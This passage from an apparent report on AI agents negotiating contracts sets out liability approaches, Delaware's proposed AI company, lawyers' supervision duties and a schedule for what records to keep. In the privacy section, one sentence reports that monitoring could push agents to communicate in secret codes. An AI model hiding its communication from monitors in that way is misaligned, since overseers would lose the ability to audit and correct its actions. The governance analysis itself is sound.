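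Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that software design can address several of agency law's concerns differently from the law, and arguably more strongly. The separate program that refuses any offer above $215,000 is a simple example. With such controls, the permission settings become important evidence. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would instead look at how the person and the system worked together. Yao distinguishes between using AI purely as a tool, planning with it, and cases where it drifts off on its own.

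#### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may go further and let an AI agent run a legal entity. In July 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) described an "artificial intelligence company" that could own property, take on obligations and be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or a company, would have to give it enough capital. The member would be liable for its debts only if they failed to do so or used the entity for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

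These companies would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. They would have to tell the other side that they were test entities and keep a log of their activities. According to The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a contract signed by the agent would bind the company only if the company's compliance system could prove the agent had acted within its authority. Whether a contract existed at all could therefore depend on the log.

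The proposal isn't law, and Jenkins (2026) expects legislators to receive a bill in 2027. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the two people promoting the proposal are the official who would help run the trial and the founder of the firm building the system. Their description doesn't specify what form the log must take. If it consisted of KV caches, a supplier trying to prove fraud would find it very hard to use.

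In an abstract on Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the law professor Shruti Rajagopalan considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons have acted through people whom the law could find, question and replace. Rajagopalan thinks the real question is enforcement.

| Approach | Who bears the loss | Most important evidence |
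|---|---|---|
| AI agent as an instrument (DeMott) | The company that used it, in most cases | Messages, and proof of which system sent them |
| Agency law adapted to AI | The user, if the agent had actual or apparent authority | Instructions, limits and what the other side was told |
| Type of interaction (Yao) | Depends on how the person and the system worked together | Who proposed and approved each step |
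| Delaware's AI company | The AI company, and sometimes its member | Activity log, proof of authority and capital records |

If the companies keep the messages, instructions and approvals, they will have most of the evidence that any of the four approaches requires, so they don't have to predict which one will win.

### What a supervising lawyer needs

Lawyers have a separate reason to keep records. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, lawyers must make reasonable efforts to supervise junior lawyers and nonlawyer assistants. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI and says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task.

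Rule 1.4 also requires a lawyer to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. If the purchasing manager asks why the penalty is 10.5%, the lawyer should be able to name the past contracts that used this rate and say who checked them, not just that the agents settled on it. A short source note is enough for this, but a saved cache is nearly useless unless an expert is available.

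### The case against logging everything

Storage is the smallest cost. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical list price for cloud storage, keeping the 100 messages from one negotiation for five years would cost roughly this much:

| What the company keeps | Size per deal | Five years, one deal | Monthly bill at 1,000 new deals a month* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 100 messages | 250 kilobytes | less than 0.1 cents | $0.35 |
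| Cache of the same messages, Qwen3-8B | 7.4 gigabytes | $10 | $10,000 |
| Whole contract's cache with every message | 147 gigabytes | $203 | $203,000 |

*Once the company has five years of deals in storage.

Even the largest figure is affordable for a single $200,000 order. Reading the messages is more expensive. The 100 messages contain about 37,500 words, which would take a lawyer two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute and would cost $750 at $300 an hour. If the log also contains every draft and internal discussion, lawyers for both sides may have to search all of it.

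A large log is also a privacy risk. In May 2025, in a copyright dispute between OpenAI and news publishers, a judge in New York ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. Those users weren't parties to the case. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Monitoring could also put pressure on agents to communicate in secret codes, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

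An opponent could also use the record. A tentative message such as "we could probably live with $84,000" might help the seller more than anything in the contract. Companies may lawfully delete such material on a regular schedule before they expect a dispute. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that businesses commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others.

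This is a good reason to delete internal messages, but not messages sent to the other side. The seller has its own copy of those, so a buyer that deletes its copy only loses the ability to check the seller's version.

### What to keep at each stage

The companies could therefore keep everything they exchange, but only a short record of their internal work. For the supply deal, the rule might be:

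| Stage | What to log | Form | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | Documents read, each figure with its source, instructions and approvals | Short text record | End of 2031 |
| Inside one company | Drafts, working messages and any caches | As created | 90 days after signing |
| Between the companies | Every message, with its time and the agreed definitions | Text or fields, exactly as sent | End of 2031 |
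| The contract | Signed file, program, test cases and software versions | Original files | End of 2031, or four and a half years after the last delivery if later |
| The filing | Filed version, sources checked and the reviewer's name | PDF and text | Until all appeals end and the lawyer's own retention period expires |
| A later dispute | Saved originals, plus any translation or rerun with its settings | Originals and a written report | Until the dispute ends |

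The buyer has until early June 2031 to sue over the late delivery, and the extra months allow time for the other side to receive the claim. If English law governed the contract, the usual limit would be six years, so the companies should keep the record until the end of 2033.

Each entry an agent makes should list the agent's exact model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings. A company that wants to be able to rerun an agent that uses an open model should also keep a copy of the model. Storing Llama 3.1 8B for five years costs about $22. A company that rents its model may not be able to keep a copy, so its text record matters even more.

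When several agents share the work, no single log contains the whole history. A reviewer can reconstruct it if every entry includes the deal number and the number of the message it responds to. If the agents use a latent channel internally, the drafting agent should write its source note, such as "10.5%, from clause 12 of last year's agreement", before the system deletes the cache.

The company should store the lawyer's memo and the price limit separately and restrict access to people who need them, so that nobody accidentally hands them over with the ordinary messages. It should also name someone who can stop automatic deletion. When the machines fail to arrive on 1 June, that person should stop it the same day, including for any caches that still exist.
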